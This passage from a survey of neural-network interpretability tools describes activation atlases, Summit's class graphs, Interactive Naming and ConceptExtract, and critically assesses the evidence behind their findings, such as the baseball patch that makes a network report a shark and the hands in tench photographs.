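Some of the labels were more informative than the pictures. Cells that show only water support "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus", so the surroundings count as evidence for the animal. ImageNet has very few classes for people, but the atlas has a large region of people, and its cells support things that people hold, wear or do, such as "hammer", "bow tie" and "basketball". The skin colour in these images was uniform. Carter and colleagues suspected that this reflected the training photographs, but they did not measure it.

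They also traced paths across the map. One seemed to go from a single person to a crowd, and another from water to beach to rocky cliffs. But they drew these paths on the flat map after seeing it, and warned that they did not know what the paths looked like in the original space.

Comparing atlases of different layers suggested how concepts form. Cells that support "cabbage" show vague textures in an early layer and generic leaves in mixed4c. In mixed5b, the last layer before the class scores, they show curled, rounded leaves. Sand and water appear separately in mixed4c, where both support "sandbar", but a single cell in mixed5b shows them together.

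For a single class, the program can fade out every cell that contributes little to it. Doing this for "fireboat" in layer mixed4d leaves three clusters, which show windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network has to rely on the water and cranes to tell the two apart. Carter and colleagues said they had cherry-picked the examples in this comparison for brevity.

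A class activation atlas maps only the activations that matter for one class. Carter's post on Google's research blog (2019) shows several. The one for "red fox" contains pointed ears and white snouts but also woods and snow, and the one for "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms.

### Patches that change the answer

The most useful findings came from maps that compare two similar classes. The program positions each activation horizontally by how much more it supports one class than the other, and uses t-SNE to group similar activations vertically. If the network uses an unexpected feature near one edge as evidence for that class, adding the feature to a photograph should push the network's answer toward the class.

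On the map for "snorkel" and "scuba diver", the scuba side had a round, shiny, metallic object that supported "steam locomotive" most strongly. The network seemed to be using its locomotive detectors to recognize air tanks. On the map for "grey whale" and "great white shark", the shark side had something like a baseball, apparently because red stitching on white leather resembles teeth and gums. For "frying pan" and "wok", the wok side had noodles.

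To test the shark prediction, Carter and colleagues pasted a small picture of a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top answer became "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the answer became "baseball". They report that these results closely followed the pattern of the earlier examples. The noodles lowered the score for "frying pan" less. Carter and colleagues thought this made sense because the noodles lay closer to the middle of the map.

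They then ran sets of ten patches on 1,000 training photographs of the class they wanted to change. On average, the patches made the network classify about 2 in 5 photographs as the target class, and about 1 in 2 when the researchers could choose the best corner and the most effective size for each. They compared every patch with one made of random noise, to check that it was not just covering up the whale or the frying pan. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases*, a post by two of the researchers, reports that the noodle patch succeeded 45% of the time and some other patches up to 93%.

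The same post distinguishes two kinds of mistake. Noodles probably appear with woks in the training photographs, so the network learned a real correlation that does not define a wok. In the baseball and air tank examples, one detector serves two classes that have only their appearance in common. More photographs of noodles in frying pans might fix the first kind of mistake, but the fix for the second is less obvious.

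These findings reach the second of the four levels, because the maps suggested them and the network's outputs on altered photographs confirmed them. Carter told VentureBeat, in *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases*, that the team had not known about the noodles before seeing the atlas. Nobody retrained the network or corrected the fault. Carter and colleagues also did not count how many training photographs of woks and frying pans contain noodles, so that explanation remains a suspicion.

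The success rates cover only patches that the researchers selected. Carter and colleagues say that some pairs of classes yielded no such patches and that some odd-looking icons had no effect, but the article does not count these failures. So 2 in 5 is the share of photographs whose classification a chosen patch changed, and it does not measure how often a new user's own guesses from an atlas would be right. Measuring that would require writing down a prediction for each of, say, fifty pairs of classes before testing any of them.

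The noise patch is also a fairly weak control. It shows that hiding part of the picture didn't cause the change, but pasting in a picture of another real object, such as a teapot, would have better tested whether the baseball in particular mattered.

Later work found such patches without a map. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, built a program that optimizes synthetic patches to cause a particular mistake, then searches 265,457 real images for those that produce the most similar activations near the end of the network. It found working patches for all nine earlier ImageNet examples they knew of, three of which came from the atlas article. In most cases these resembled the originals, which supports what the atlas researchers had inferred from their maps.

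The program also tested 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse. Of the 50,000 real images it selected, 6.9% changed the network's answer to the target class at least half the time. When the goal was to make the network mistake one class for an unrelated one, such as clothes for vehicles, only one image in 1,000 did. All three atlas examples involve classes that look alike or appear in similar scenes, so they are cases where mistakes are easiest to cause.

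Classes can also be too similar for pictures to help. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) reports no evidence that feature visualization could suggest a patch that makes a network mistake an Indian elephant for an African one. Carter and colleagues had expected a more systematic search to work better, but they pointed out that the atlas had revealed such patches before they knew to look for them. That seems fair, because the atlas showed them what to search for, even though a program can now do most of the searching.

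### What the map can get wrong

Each image in an atlas is generated from the average of the activations in one grid cell, and that average may not match the activation from any real input. If a cell contains the activations (10, 0) and (0, 10) from two photographs, the program draws an image for (5, 5), which neither photograph produced. The problem is worse when a cell contains dissimilar activations, which can happen because the grid divides the flat map, not the original space, and UMAP can put distant points side by side.

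A clustering method such as k-means would keep each average close to real activations. Carter and colleagues tried three such methods but went back to the grid because, judging by eye, they found the pictures from the clusters worse and harder to interpret. Clearer pictures are not necessarily more accurate. The atlas also shows synthetic images instead of photographs, so a viewer has no dataset examples to check a suspicious cell against.

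An atlas shows only activations that are common enough in its sample. An activation that occurs once in 10,000 samples would turn up about ten times among 100,000, and even if all ten fell in the same cell, the notebook would leave it blank. A rare but dangerous response could therefore be missing from the map. The photographs also have to resemble the ones the user cares about, because an atlas made from ImageNet doesn't show how GoogLeNet responds to hospital scans, for example.

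The layout depends on UMAP's settings, and t-SNE may give a different map of the same data. Large grid cells can also hide a feature by averaging it with its neighbours.

The atlases of two layers also do not line up. Similar features land in unrelated places, and no line connects the eyes in one layer with the faces in the next. Summit, from the same year, draws such connections. The maps of two slightly different networks are also very hard for a person to compare, which led Carter and colleagues to call the atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve a model step by step. An atlas takes from several minutes to several hours to compute. Concept atlases, which arrived a few years later, instead arrange scores of how relevant each part of the network was to its answer.

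### Who used it

Carter and colleagues report no user study, and the people who found the baseball and noodle examples had also built the method. Their article was reviewed, and they released notebooks so that others could make atlases, but neither the review nor the notebooks tested whether newcomers read the map correctly.

The closest thing to an outside test was informal. In *Shark or Baseball?* (2019), the magazine WIRED reported that Carter took some of the synthetic images to his daughter's school, where a class of seven-year-olds quickly identified one as a dog's ear. Recognizing an ear is much easier than working out what the network does with it. In the same report, Olah said that people who interpret networks often worry that they are fooling themselves. Jeff Clune, who had worked on the Deep Visualization Toolbox but not on the atlas, called the atlas a useful step forward, though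 of somewhat limited use for now because networks were growing faster than the methods for understanding them.

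## 2019: Summit and graphs of the channels a class uses

Fred Hohman, Haekyu Park, Caleb Robinson and Duen Horng Chau built Summit at Georgia Tech. Unlike activation atlases, it draws links between layers, for one class at a time. A user who selects "white wolf" sees the channels that respond most strongly to photographs of white wolves and the strongest links between those channels. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) calls this an attribution graph. Researchers later used the same name for graphs of how a language model produces a single answer, so "class graph" is less ambiguous.

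Hohman and colleagues wanted to summarize whole classes, because tools that explain one photograph at a time leave the user to find the common parts by hand. CNNVis drew links between layers but did not scale to large datasets with many classes. Summit uses all 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, whereas activation atlases rely on random samples.

The network is again InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet). Its top five predictions include the correct class for 89.5% of photographs. Most of the network consists of nine modules, each made of convolutional layers that run side by side. Summit treats the output of each module as one layer. From input to output, these layers are mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b.

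### Counting the channels that respond to a class

Summit first finds which channels respond most to each class. It runs a photograph through the network and keeps one number for each channel, the highest activation anywhere on the channel's map. Hohman and colleagues preferred the maximum to the average because an average dilutes a strong response in a small area. If a wheel channel reaches 10 at 4 of its 196 positions and stays at 0 elsewhere, its average is only about 0.2. However, the maximum doesn't distinguish a channel that reaches 10 in one corner from one that reaches 10 across the whole photograph.

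The program then turns the maxima in each layer into shares. If z_j is the maximum of channel j and the layer has C channels, the share of channel j is

share_j = z_j ÷ (z_1 + z_2 + … + z_C)

Summit sorts the channels by share and, starting from the largest, keeps as many as it can without the total going over 3%. Suppose the four largest shares for a photograph are 1.4%, 0.9%, 0.5% and 0.4%. The running totals are 1.4%, 2.3%, 2.8% and 3.2%, so Summit keeps the first three channels. It drops the fourth even though, in a layer of 512 channels, that channel's share is about twice the average of 0.2%.

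The paper's formula applies the rule this way, but in its explanation in words, the program records channels until the total exceeds 3%, which could be read as including the fourth channel. The two versions differ by at most one channel per photograph and layer, which probably matters little after more than a thousand photographs. The difference could matter for a photograph in which a single channel has a share above 3%, because the formula would then keep no channels, although Hohman and colleagues wanted a rule that copes with one dominant channel.

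They had also considered keeping a fixed number of channels per photograph. If that number were ten, a photograph that activates one channel very strongly would still contribute nine weak ones, while a photograph that activates thirty channels about equally would lose twenty. A limit on the total share adapts to both cases. It also suited the data, because in most photographs a few channels had much higher maxima than the rest.

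Finally, for every class and every channel, the program counts how many of the class's photographs had that channel among the ones it kept. ImageNet has about 1,200 photographs per class on average. If the program kept a channel for fingers in 900 photographs of tench (a yellow-brown freshwater fish), that channel's entry for the tench class would be 900. This step takes little computation because each photograph only has to be run through the network once.

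The counts include every photograph with the class's label, whether or not the network classified it correctly. An engineer who wants to know why the network misclassifies some photographs would need a separate graph of just those photographs. The method can build a graph from any set of images, even a single one.

### Linking one layer to the next

The program also estimates how much each channel in one layer influences each channel in the next, because the counts don't show how a channel comes to respond as it does.

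In a simple network, the influence of one neuron on another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. Convolutional layers are more complicated. The filter of a later channel has one slice for each earlier channel. The network slides each slice over the matching earlier map, which produces a new map for each earlier channel, and then adds these maps together, position by position:

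Y_j = X_1 ∗ K_1j + X_2 ∗ K_2j + … + X_C ∗ K_Cj

Here X_i is the map of earlier channel i, K_ij is the slice of later channel j's filter that reads it, ∗ means sliding one over the other, and Y_j is the later channel's map. The contribution of earlier channel i is the map X_i ∗ K_ij, and Summit again reduces the map to its highest value:

influence of i on j = max(X_i ∗ K_ij)

Hohman and colleagues mention other ways to reduce the map, such as summing its values. They chose the maximum because they wanted to know how strongly a dog's ear contributes to the next channel, not how many places the ear appears in.

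For each photograph, the program keeps the five earlier channels with the most influence on each later channel. It uses a fixed number because the influences were less often steeply distributed than the activations. The strength of the link between two channels is the number of the class's photographs in which the earlier channel is in the later one's top five. When a route between two main layers passes through an inner layer of a module, its strength is the smaller of the counts for its two links.

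The maximum can give a misleading ranking. Suppose a later channel has only two positions and three earlier channels, A, B and C. A contributes 5 at the first position and 0 at the second, B contributes 1 and 3, and C contributes −5 and 1. The later channel's map is the sum, (1, 4), so it responds mainly at the second position. Summit would rank A first, with an influence of 5, although A contributes nothing at that position. B, which contributes most of the response there, would come second. C would come last, with 1, and the ranking would not show its main effect, which is to suppress the later channel at the first position. A link in the graph therefore means that the earlier channel strongly raises the later one somewhere in many photographs, but not necessarily where the later channel responds. Hohman and colleagues don't report how often the two places differ.

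### Cutting the network down to one graph

For each class, the counts and links form a graph of the whole network, typically with a few thousand channels and a few hundred thousand links. That is too many to look at, so Summit finds the important part using Personalized PageRank, a variant of the method Google developed to rank web pages.

PageRank gives every item a score and repeatedly passes the scores along the links, so an item ranks highly if it has strong links to other items that rank highly. The personalized version also pulls the scores back toward a starting preference. In Summit, the preference for a channel comes from its activation count for the class. In each round, the program computes

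new score = d × (score received over links) + (1 − d) × (channel's share of the preference)

where d, often set to 0.85, determines how much the links matter compared with the counts. Suppose a neighbouring channel has a score of 0.010 and 40% of its link strength leads to the channel in question. That channel receives 0.004. If its share of the preference is 0.002, and no other channel passes anything to it, its new score is 0.85 × 0.004 + 0.15 × 0.002 = 0.0037. A channel with a modest count can therefore rank highly if it is closely tied to important channels.

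Before the first round, the program divides each layer's counts by the largest count in that layer, so that every layer's preferences lie between 0 and 1. Without this adjustment, channels in mixed3a and mixed5b would tend to score too low, because these layers are at the two ends and each links to only one other layer. The program runs 100 rounds, which takes about 30 seconds for a class.

It then keeps each layer's highest-scoring channels until their scores add up to 7.5% of the layer's total, the same kind of rule it uses for activations. The few channels left in each layer and the links between them form the class graph.

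Hohman and colleagues chose the three limits (3%, five and 7.5%) after looking at how the values were distributed. With a limit of 2% instead of 3%, the photograph in the earlier example would contribute one channel instead of three. They report few differences in their tests as the number of images grew, but they do not compare graphs made with different limits. A user can't tell from the display whether a missing channel was irrelevant or narrowly excluded.

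A larger limitation is that the procedure never uses the class score. TCAV and the attribution formula in the Building Blocks interfaces measure how the score changes when activations change. Summit measures which channels a class's photographs activate and which earlier channels feed into those channels. If nearly all lighthouse photographs include the sky, sky channels will probably appear in the lighthouse graph, even if the network would recognize a lighthouse equally well in front of a brick wall. Hohman and colleagues noted that researchers had no agreed way to compute attribution. They suggested that future versions could start from relevance scores, which trace a class score back through the network, instead of activations.

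Counting over a whole class also doesn't record which channels respond together. If half of a class's photographs show the inside of a church and half the outside, the graph will include channels for both pews and spires, though hardly any photograph activates both. The user may then wrongly conclude that a typical photograph in the class shows both.

### What the user sees

Summit has three linked views. The first is a map of all 1,000 classes, with one dot per class. UMAP arranges the dots by the classes' activation counts in one layer, so classes that activate similar channels lie close together. Users can switch layers with a small diagram of the network above the map, and the dots move to their new positions. Summit starts each layer's layout from the previous one, which makes a class easier to follow between layers.

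A list below the map sorts the classes by how similar their counts are to those of the selected class. Each entry shows the class's accuracy and a small chart of the probabilities the network gave the class's photographs. The user can also sort the list by accuracy to find the classes on which the network does worst.

The main view shows the class graph, with mixed5b at the top and mixed3a at the bottom. A synthetic image stands for each channel, and the image is larger if the channel was selected in more photographs. Thicker lines mark more frequent links. Pointing at a channel highlights its links and shows ten dataset examples, and moving the pointer across it shows four other synthetic images of that channel. A slider can hide the less important channels when a graph is too crowded.

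All the heavy computation happens in advance, so users need only a web browser. Hohman and colleagues prepared all 1,000 classes in under 24 hours on a workstation with eight graphics processors, and a single class takes one processor a few minutes. They put the tool, its code and its data online for anyone to use.

The shape of a graph can be informative before the user looks closely at any channel. In mixed5a, the strawberry class has only a few large channels, while the drum class has many smaller ones. Hohman and colleagues concluded that the network already has specific detectors for strawberries at this layer but needs to combine several to represent a drum. This reading is reasonable because the program keeps the same share of the total for every class, so a class with few channels must have its scores concentrated in them. In the white wolf graph, early layers have channels for fur,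 ears and eyes, and later layers have channels for faces and bodies. These observations are at the first of the four levels of finding.

### Hands in the tench graph

InceptionV1 recognizes tench accurately. When Hohman and colleagues followed the tench graph upward from its first layer, they found no channels for fish or water, but many for fingers, hands and people. The first channels for fish and scales appeared in mixed4d, more than halfway through the nine layers. These responded only to the body of the fish, not to its eyes, face or fins. One channel responded to hands holding fish, and it was linked to earlier channels for scales, people and fish.

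The dataset examples for these channels included many patches of fingers holding a fish, so the researchers looked at the photographs labelled "tench" and found that most showed a person holding one, presumably after catching it. They concluded that the network represents a tench by combining detectors for people with detectors for brown, scaly bodies.

Looking at the photographs was a check outside the tool that anyone can repeat, so the finding that they show anglers reaches the second level. But this check doesn't confirm that the network's prediction depends on hands. Hands in the photographs will activate hand channels whether or not the network needs hands to recognize a tench, and Summit's counts can't distinguish these possibilities. The claim about the network is quite plausible, but it is still at the first level.

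The researchers could have tested this fairly simply by covering the hands in the tench photographs and measuring how many the network still recognized, or by testing it on photographs of tench in water. They could also have pasted hands onto photographs of other fish to see whether the network's answer moved toward "tench", as the atlas researchers did with a baseball and a whale. If accuracy barely changed in these tests, the network would be detecting the hands without depending on them much. If accuracy fell sharply, relying on hands to identify a tench would be the same kind of mistake as relying on noodles to identify a wok.

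High accuracy doesn't settle the question either. The test photographs probably contain as many anglers as the training photographs, so a network that relied on hands would still do well on them but fail on pictures from an underwater camera. A tool like Summit could help most with this kind of fault, which can't be detected from ordinary accuracy figures. Hohman and colleagues did not collect new photographs or retrain the network.

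The researchers also checked lionfish as a contrast. Lionfish have venomous spines and people rarely hold them, so the lionfish graph should contain no channels for people, and it contained none. This makes it less likely that such channels appear in the graphs of all fish classes because of some quirk in the method. But the researchers tested the prediction inside the tool and on one class, so the result is weak evidence about whether the network relies on hands to recognize tench.

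The lionfish graph was also surprising, with few channels for parts of a fish and many for textures, such as stripes and quills. No strongly active channel responded to orange fish in water until the final layers, where one did, drawing on the stripe and quill channels. Hohman and colleagues inferred that the network represents a lionfish as a striped body in water with long, thin quills. They argued that knowing such combinations can help people deploy a network with more confidence. That may be so, but this finding is also at the first level, so it is too early to base confidence on it. A first test could have been to remove the stripes from a few photographs of lionfish, or to add stripes to photographs of another fish.

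### Horsecarts, bears and early answers

On the map of classes, Hohman and colleagues noticed that some dots jumped a long way from one layer to the next. The classes that moved most were either combinations of other classes or had mixed associations. In the early layers, "horsecart" was close to machines, including harvesters, threshers and snowplows. In the middle layers, it moved near animals such as bison, wild boar and oxen, and in the last layer it returned to the machines. The class graph for "horsecart" contained people, spoked wheels, the hips of horses and, in later layers, the bodies of horses with saddles and gear.

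This is a first-level finding as well. The pictures in the graph help explain the movement, because a horsecart is part animal and part machine. However, neighbours on a UMAP map can be misleading, and the paper doesn't make clear whether the researchers took them from the map or from the sorted list. The list is the better source because it compares the counts directly. Early channels respond mostly to simple patterns, and a cart could resemble a harvester at that stage because both have spokes and bars. The movement therefore doesn't show that the network first identifies a horsecart as one thing and later as another.

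Hohman and colleagues compared the class graphs for black bears and brown bears by finding the channels they shared. The graphs shared many channels in mixed4c. Nearer the output, they had separate channels for black fur, brown fur and each bear's face, though some shared channels still represented bears in general. The researchers concluded that the network appears to tell the two apart by colour, as people probably would.

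They cautioned that this was only one example and that the features a network uses to separate classes probably don't always match human expectations. They saw class graphs as a way for researchers to test such ideas, but here the graphs only gave them an idea to test. Photographs of black bears contain black fur, so a channel for black fur would appear in the graph whether the decision depended on the colour, the shape of the head or the forest behind the bear. Recolouring the fur in a set of photographs and counting how often the network's answer changed would have tested the idea directly. Without such a test, the finding stays at the first level.

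Summit could display only one class graph at a time, so comparing the bears took extra work outside the interface. Hohman and colleagues proposed adding automatic comparison to a later version. They also proposed searching many graphs for common patterns, such as three channels that all mammals share or a single path common to every kind of car.

Some classes, including zebras and green mambas, had only a few important channels in the middle layers. If those channels hold enough information to identify a zebra, the network might not need its remaining layers for that class. Hohman and colleagues therefore outlined a classifier that would base its decision on the maximum of each class's most important channels, from any layer. They did not build it, so this remains a first-level finding with a proposed action. They also suggested that the pattern might have another cause, because InceptionV1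 has extra outputs partway through the network during training, and these may have encouraged the middle layers to identify classes early.

### Five channels in every graph

While browsing, the researchers noticed channels that seemed to respond to irrelevant features of any photograph. Channel 67 of mixed3a, for example, responded to the frame of the image. They found five such channels, two in mixed3a and three in mixed3b, and checked that these responded regardless of class, first by hand in more than 100 classes and then by computation in all 1,000.

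The method selects channels by how strongly they activate, so a channel that is very active on every photograph always makes the 3% cut. The five channels therefore looked important for tench, wolves and drums alike. Hohman and colleagues excluded them from the calculation and generated all the class graphs again, but left the network itself unchanged.

This is the best-supported finding in the paper. The researchers noticed it in the tool and confirmed it with a computation over every class. It reaches the third level because they acted on it, though the change was to Summit itself. To reach the fourth level, they would have had to report how much the new graphs differed from the old ones. They judged the channels irrelevant from what the channels respond to. Nobody switched off the frame channel to see whether the network's accuracy dropped, so that channel may still do something useful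 for the later layers.

Removing five channels fixed the worst cases, but other channels can have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose one channel is counted in 900 of 1,200 tench photographs and in about 900 photographs of every other class. Another is counted in 600 tench photographs but in only about 20 photographs of most other classes. Summit draws the first channel larger in the tench graph, although the second is far more specific to tench. Dividing each count by the channel's average over all classes would show this difference. Hohman, Park and colleagues published a notebook that finds the channels all classes use most in each layer, so the numbers for such a correction were available. The description of Summit includes no correction beyond excluding the five channels.

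### Plans for trials

Summit's developers found the anglers, the bears and the frame channel themselves. The paper has no user study, expert case study or comparison with another tool. Its evaluation consists entirely of "exploration scenarios", which describe what the researchers did, unlike the scenarios with Susan and Alice in the ActiVis paper. Summit's scenarios can't show whether someone else would have spotted the hands or stopped to look at the original photographs.

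Hohman and colleagues showed Summit to machine-learning researchers and scientists at industrial and government laboratories, and discussed long-term studies in which these people would try it on their own models. They wanted to learn whether it would influence network design, prompt people to collect more data for poorly represented classes, or reveal hidden properties of networks already in use. All of these outcomes would have required practitioners to act on what they saw, which the paper's findings mostly do not cover. The studies would also have tested the method on other networks, since they had demonstrated it only on InceptionV1. They expected networks with connections that skip layers to need small changes to the calculation.

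No such trial appears to have been published. *Scaling Deep Learning Interpretability by Visualizing Activation and Attribution Summarizations* (Chau and Hohman, 2020) was a talk about Summit at a conference run by the chip maker Nvidia. More than a year after the original paper, Hohman's doctoral dissertation, *Interactive Scalable Interfaces for Machine Learning Interpretability* (2020), still described the trial as something researchers could do. They could give a tool such as Summit to a development team and follow its use over a long period, through interaction logs or by observing the team at work. The dissertation lists a deployment at Microsoft for another of his tools, Gamut, which displays a much simpler kind of model as a set of curves. For Summit, it lists a NASA fellowship and a Microsoft award.

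Hohman's work on Gamut also gives a reason to have run a trial of Summit. He had studied Gamut with practitioners at Microsoft, some of whom asked to use it in their own work. He reports that the practitioners were eager to trust explanations and neglected the scepticism they usually apply to their data and models. A class graph could easily have the same effect, since its pictures of hands and fish make a convincing explanation. A trial could have counted how many engineers, after seeing the graph, went on to test whether the network needs the hands to recognise the fish.

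## 2018–2021: people naming, grouping and refining concepts

Summit's developers described one channel as responding to hands holding fish, and they based their conclusions about tench on descriptions like this one. They did not check whether other people would describe the channel the same way. Three systems from 2018 to 2021 made more use of people's judgements about concepts. With Interactive Naming, people sort a network's responses into groups and name each group. With ConceptExtract, a user teaches a program to recognize a concept by giving it examples. NeuroCartography groups channels automatically, and its developers asked people whether the groups made sense.

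### Interactive Naming: five people sort the same heatmaps

In *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues studied a network that identifies 200 bird species. They wanted to explain each of its answers with a few words chosen by a person, such as "eye" and "closed wing". The answers depend on a late layer of 4,096 units, too many to name.

They therefore trained a small explanation network for each species. It compresses the 4,096 activations into five numbers, called X-features, whose weighted sum approximates the species' score. Using the explanation networks left accuracy unchanged for eleven of the 12 species in the study and raised it slightly for one. The approximated scores were typically off by 0.2 to 0.5, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 50.

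For each photograph, the program keeps the smallest set of X-features that supplies at least 90% of the positive part of the score. If the five contributions are 12, 7, 1.5, 0.5 and −2, the positive part is 21, and the program keeps the first two features because they supply 19 of it, just over 90%. Across the study's 691 photographs, the program kept about 1,500 activations, roughly two per photograph. It draws each one as a heatmap over the photograph, highlighting the region that caused it.

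The annotator sees all the heatmaps for one species together, but not which X-feature produced each one. She drags similar heatmaps into groups and names the groups. She can merge groups and leave out any heatmap she finds confusing. Five people did this for all 12 species. The researchers asked them not to create groups for only one or two photographs, and later deleted the few groups that had fewer than three heatmaps.

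For most species, the annotators left between 20% and 40% of the heatmaps unnamed. At least one heatmap had a name in the great majority of photographs, but most annotators named every heatmap in fewer than half of the photographs. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues explained that one strong activation usually dominates the decision and the weaker ones are harder to recognize. If so, the names cover more of the classifier's behaviour than these counts suggest. The paper doesn't report the share of heatmaps named when each is weighted by its contribution to the score, which would have tested this explanation.

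Some of the unnamed heatmaps highlighted the edge of the image or an unclear patch of background, like the frame channel in Summit. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues suggested treating these as possible signs of a problem with the classifier. Others made sense to the annotator, but there were too few similar heatmaps to form a group.

### How far the annotators agreed

The five annotators mostly agreed on which heatmaps deserved a name. All five named the largest share of the heatmaps, and none of them named the next largest share. On average, two annotators both named 79% of the heatmaps that at least one of them had named.

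To compare the groups, a program matched one annotator's groups with another's so that matched groups shared as many heatmaps as possible. With one-to-one matching, they shared 78% of the heatmaps that both annotators had named. Allowing one group to match several smaller ones raised this to 91%.

In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Hamidi-Haines and colleagues (2019) illustrated the two rules with one pair of annotators, whose groups overlapped on 56 heatmaps in total. One-to-one matching paired "wing" with "open wing" (23 shared heatmaps), "eye" with "eye" (12) and "beak" with "nose" (7), for a total of 42 (75%). The looser rule recovered 54 (96%) because it also matched one person's "eye" with the other's "head" and "head & wing".

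These percentages are hard to interpret because neither version of the paper gives a baseline. If two people each split the heatmaps at random into two equal groups, the best one-to-one matching will cover about half of them. The looser rule is even easier to satisfy, since it gives perfect agreement whenever one annotator puts everything into a single group. The real annotators made more groups than in these examples, so their agreement is probably well above chance, but the paper doesn't show by how much.

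Participants agreed less about names. In one-to-one matches, the names were equivalent for 57% of the shared heatmaps. This rose to 98% when the researchers also accepted pairs in which one name described part of the other, such as "wing" and "wing and eye". The researchers concluded that the exact meanings of the names vary between people and should not be trusted.

The names also matched the X-features only loosely. The share of heatmaps that fell under the most common name for their X-feature ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the species and the annotator. A tool that gave each feature a single label would therefore often mislabel what the feature responds to in a particular photograph.

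Once the concepts are named, the program can summarize the typical reasons for an answer. According to one annotator's names, the network recognized 88% of its black-capped vireos, a small songbird, by the "eye" alone. Hamidi-Haines and colleagues pointed out that this could make a practitioner doubt the classifier, or could persuade an expert that the eye is enough to identify the bird. But for this species, the annotators' matched groups had equivalent names for only 35% of the shared heatmaps on average, so another person's summary might have used "head" instead. The researchers did not test the finding by covering the birds' eyes to see whether the network still recognized them.

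### ConceptExtract: teaching a program a concept

TCAV depends on examples that an analyst collects beforehand, and some of the groups ACE finds automatically mean nothing to a person. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) presents ConceptExtract, a system that searches the images while the user decides what counts as an example.

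The program cuts the photographs into patches, either rectangles or superpixels (irregular areas of similar pixels). It runs every patch through the network and records the activations at one late layer. A t-SNE map then places similar patches near each other, and a layout algorithm moves overlapping patches into free spaces nearby. The user can colour the patches by whether the network made a mistake and start with its failures.

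Suppose a user sees a cluster of orange and black stripes among the mistakes. She marks four or five patches that show stripes and the same number that don't. The program makes altered copies, for example flipped, rotated or blurred, until it has 200 of each kind. It then trains a two-layer network, called a concept extractor, on the recorded activations. This took about 50 seconds on the researchers' graphics card. The extractor gives every patch a confidence score between 0 and 1 for stripes.

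She then looks at the high-scoring patches, marks any without stripes as counterexamples, and retrains the extractor. After a few rounds, almost all the high-scoring patches show stripes and she can stop.

This is a form of active learning, in which a model is trained on a few labels at a time and the results of each round guide which examples to label next. Normally the program selects the examples it classifies with the least confidence. In ConceptExtract, the user selects them, and Zhao and colleagues encourage her to look for patches that the model misclassifies with high confidence. The later analysis uses only the highest-scoring patches, so those need to be correct.

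Once the concepts are finished, a bar chart shows the TCAV score of each one for each class. The program also finds the photographs that contain the 50 highest-scoring patches and tabulates their true classes against the network's predictions. This table shows whether the network makes more mistakes when the concept is present. To compare two networks, the program subtracts one network's table from the other's. With ten classes, 50 photographs give only about five per class, so a single photograph can change an entry by 20 percentage points.

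### Stripes, faces and an average of two networks

Zhao and colleagues first examined ResNet-101 on ten ImageNet classes that it classified poorly, sampling 200 photographs of each. Stripes mattered for "tabby", "tiger cat" and "tiger", according to the TCAV scores, and the network often confused these three classes in photographs with stripes.

The scores also showed that human faces mattered for "tench". Summit's tench graph came from a different network, GoogLeNet, so Zhao and colleagues suggested that the training photographs cause the pattern, whatever the network's design. Their evidence is stronger than Summit's in one way, because TCAV uses the class score and Summit does not. However, they don't report repeating the calculation against many random sets of photographs, as Kim and colleagues do to rule out chance. They also don't report testing the network on tench without people,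 which would test the finding directly.

They found that another network, DenseNet, did better than ResNet-101 on photographs with faces and worse on photographs with sky. They guessed that the two would work well together, so they averaged the networks' probabilities. The combined model's accuracy on the ten classes was 81.8%, compared with 80.5% for ResNet-101 and 80.0% for DenseNet.

This finding reaches the fourth level, but averaging two good networks usually helps, and the researchers could have tried it without seeing the tables. They didn't compare this pair with a pair chosen at random. They may also have tested the networks on photographs used to train them. ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs per class, so most of the 200 sampled from each class must have come from the training set. That would explain why ResNet-101 scored 80.5% on ten of its worst classes when its accuracy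 on new photographs from all classes is about 77%.

### Shadows on the road

The other case, detecting lost cargo on roads, is more convincing. Zhao and colleagues used a public dataset of road scenes to train a network that labels every pixel of a car's camera image as road, background or lost cargo, such as a fallen box or tyre. There were more than 4 million image patches, so they loaded only 2,533, about a thousand of which contained cargo.

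While browsing patches where the network had misclassified many pixels, the user noticed that it sometimes missed an object in the shadow of a tree. She then trained an extractor for "shadow". The table for the highest-scoring patches showed that the network did worse on images with shadows than on images with other concepts, and the TCAV scores indicated that shadows influenced all three labels.

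The researchers therefore added artificial shadows to the training images. For each piece of cargo, the program drew a random line across the box around it, darkened one side and blurred the boundary. They trained the network further on these images, then did the same with a second, stronger network called DeepLabV3+. They measured the results with intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area that both the network and the correct answer mark as cargo by the area that either marks.

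| Network | Training | Road | Lost cargo | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-FCN | Original | 75.8% | 50.6% | 95.4% |
| DenseNet-FCN | With added shadows | 83.6% | 53.1% | 96.8% |
| DeepLabV3+ | Original | 82.8% | 57.4% | 96.8% |
| DeepLabV3+ | With added shadows | 82.8% | 58.6% | 96.8% |

Here again, a finding went through all four levels, and the gain carried over to a network the user had not inspected. The gains for cargo are small but exceed the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.5 points for the first network and 0.3 for the second.

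The shadows may not explain the whole gain. In the first network, the score for road rose by 7.8 points, about three times as much as the score for cargo, although the program drew shadows only around the cargo. Some of the improvement may have come from training for longer. Zhao and colleagues could have tested this by training a copy for equally long on unaltered images, or on images with random changes in brightness. They also report no separate score for objects in shadow, where the repair should help most.

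The researchers acted as the users in both analyses, so these are usage scenarios, although the abstract calls them case studies. The only outside opinion on the road analysis came from an industry expert with more than 15 years in computer vision, who had worked on software for self-driving cars. The researchers walked him through the system on a video call. He saw great potential in it for collecting difficult cases such as objects under shadows, but he did not use it to analyse a network of his own.

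### Testing the labelling

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a person's choices produce better extractors than the usual automatic method. The road dataset includes detailed labels for the cargo, such as dogs or toy cars, so the researchers could count how many of an extractor's top-ranked patches showed the intended object. These labels were not used to train the network.

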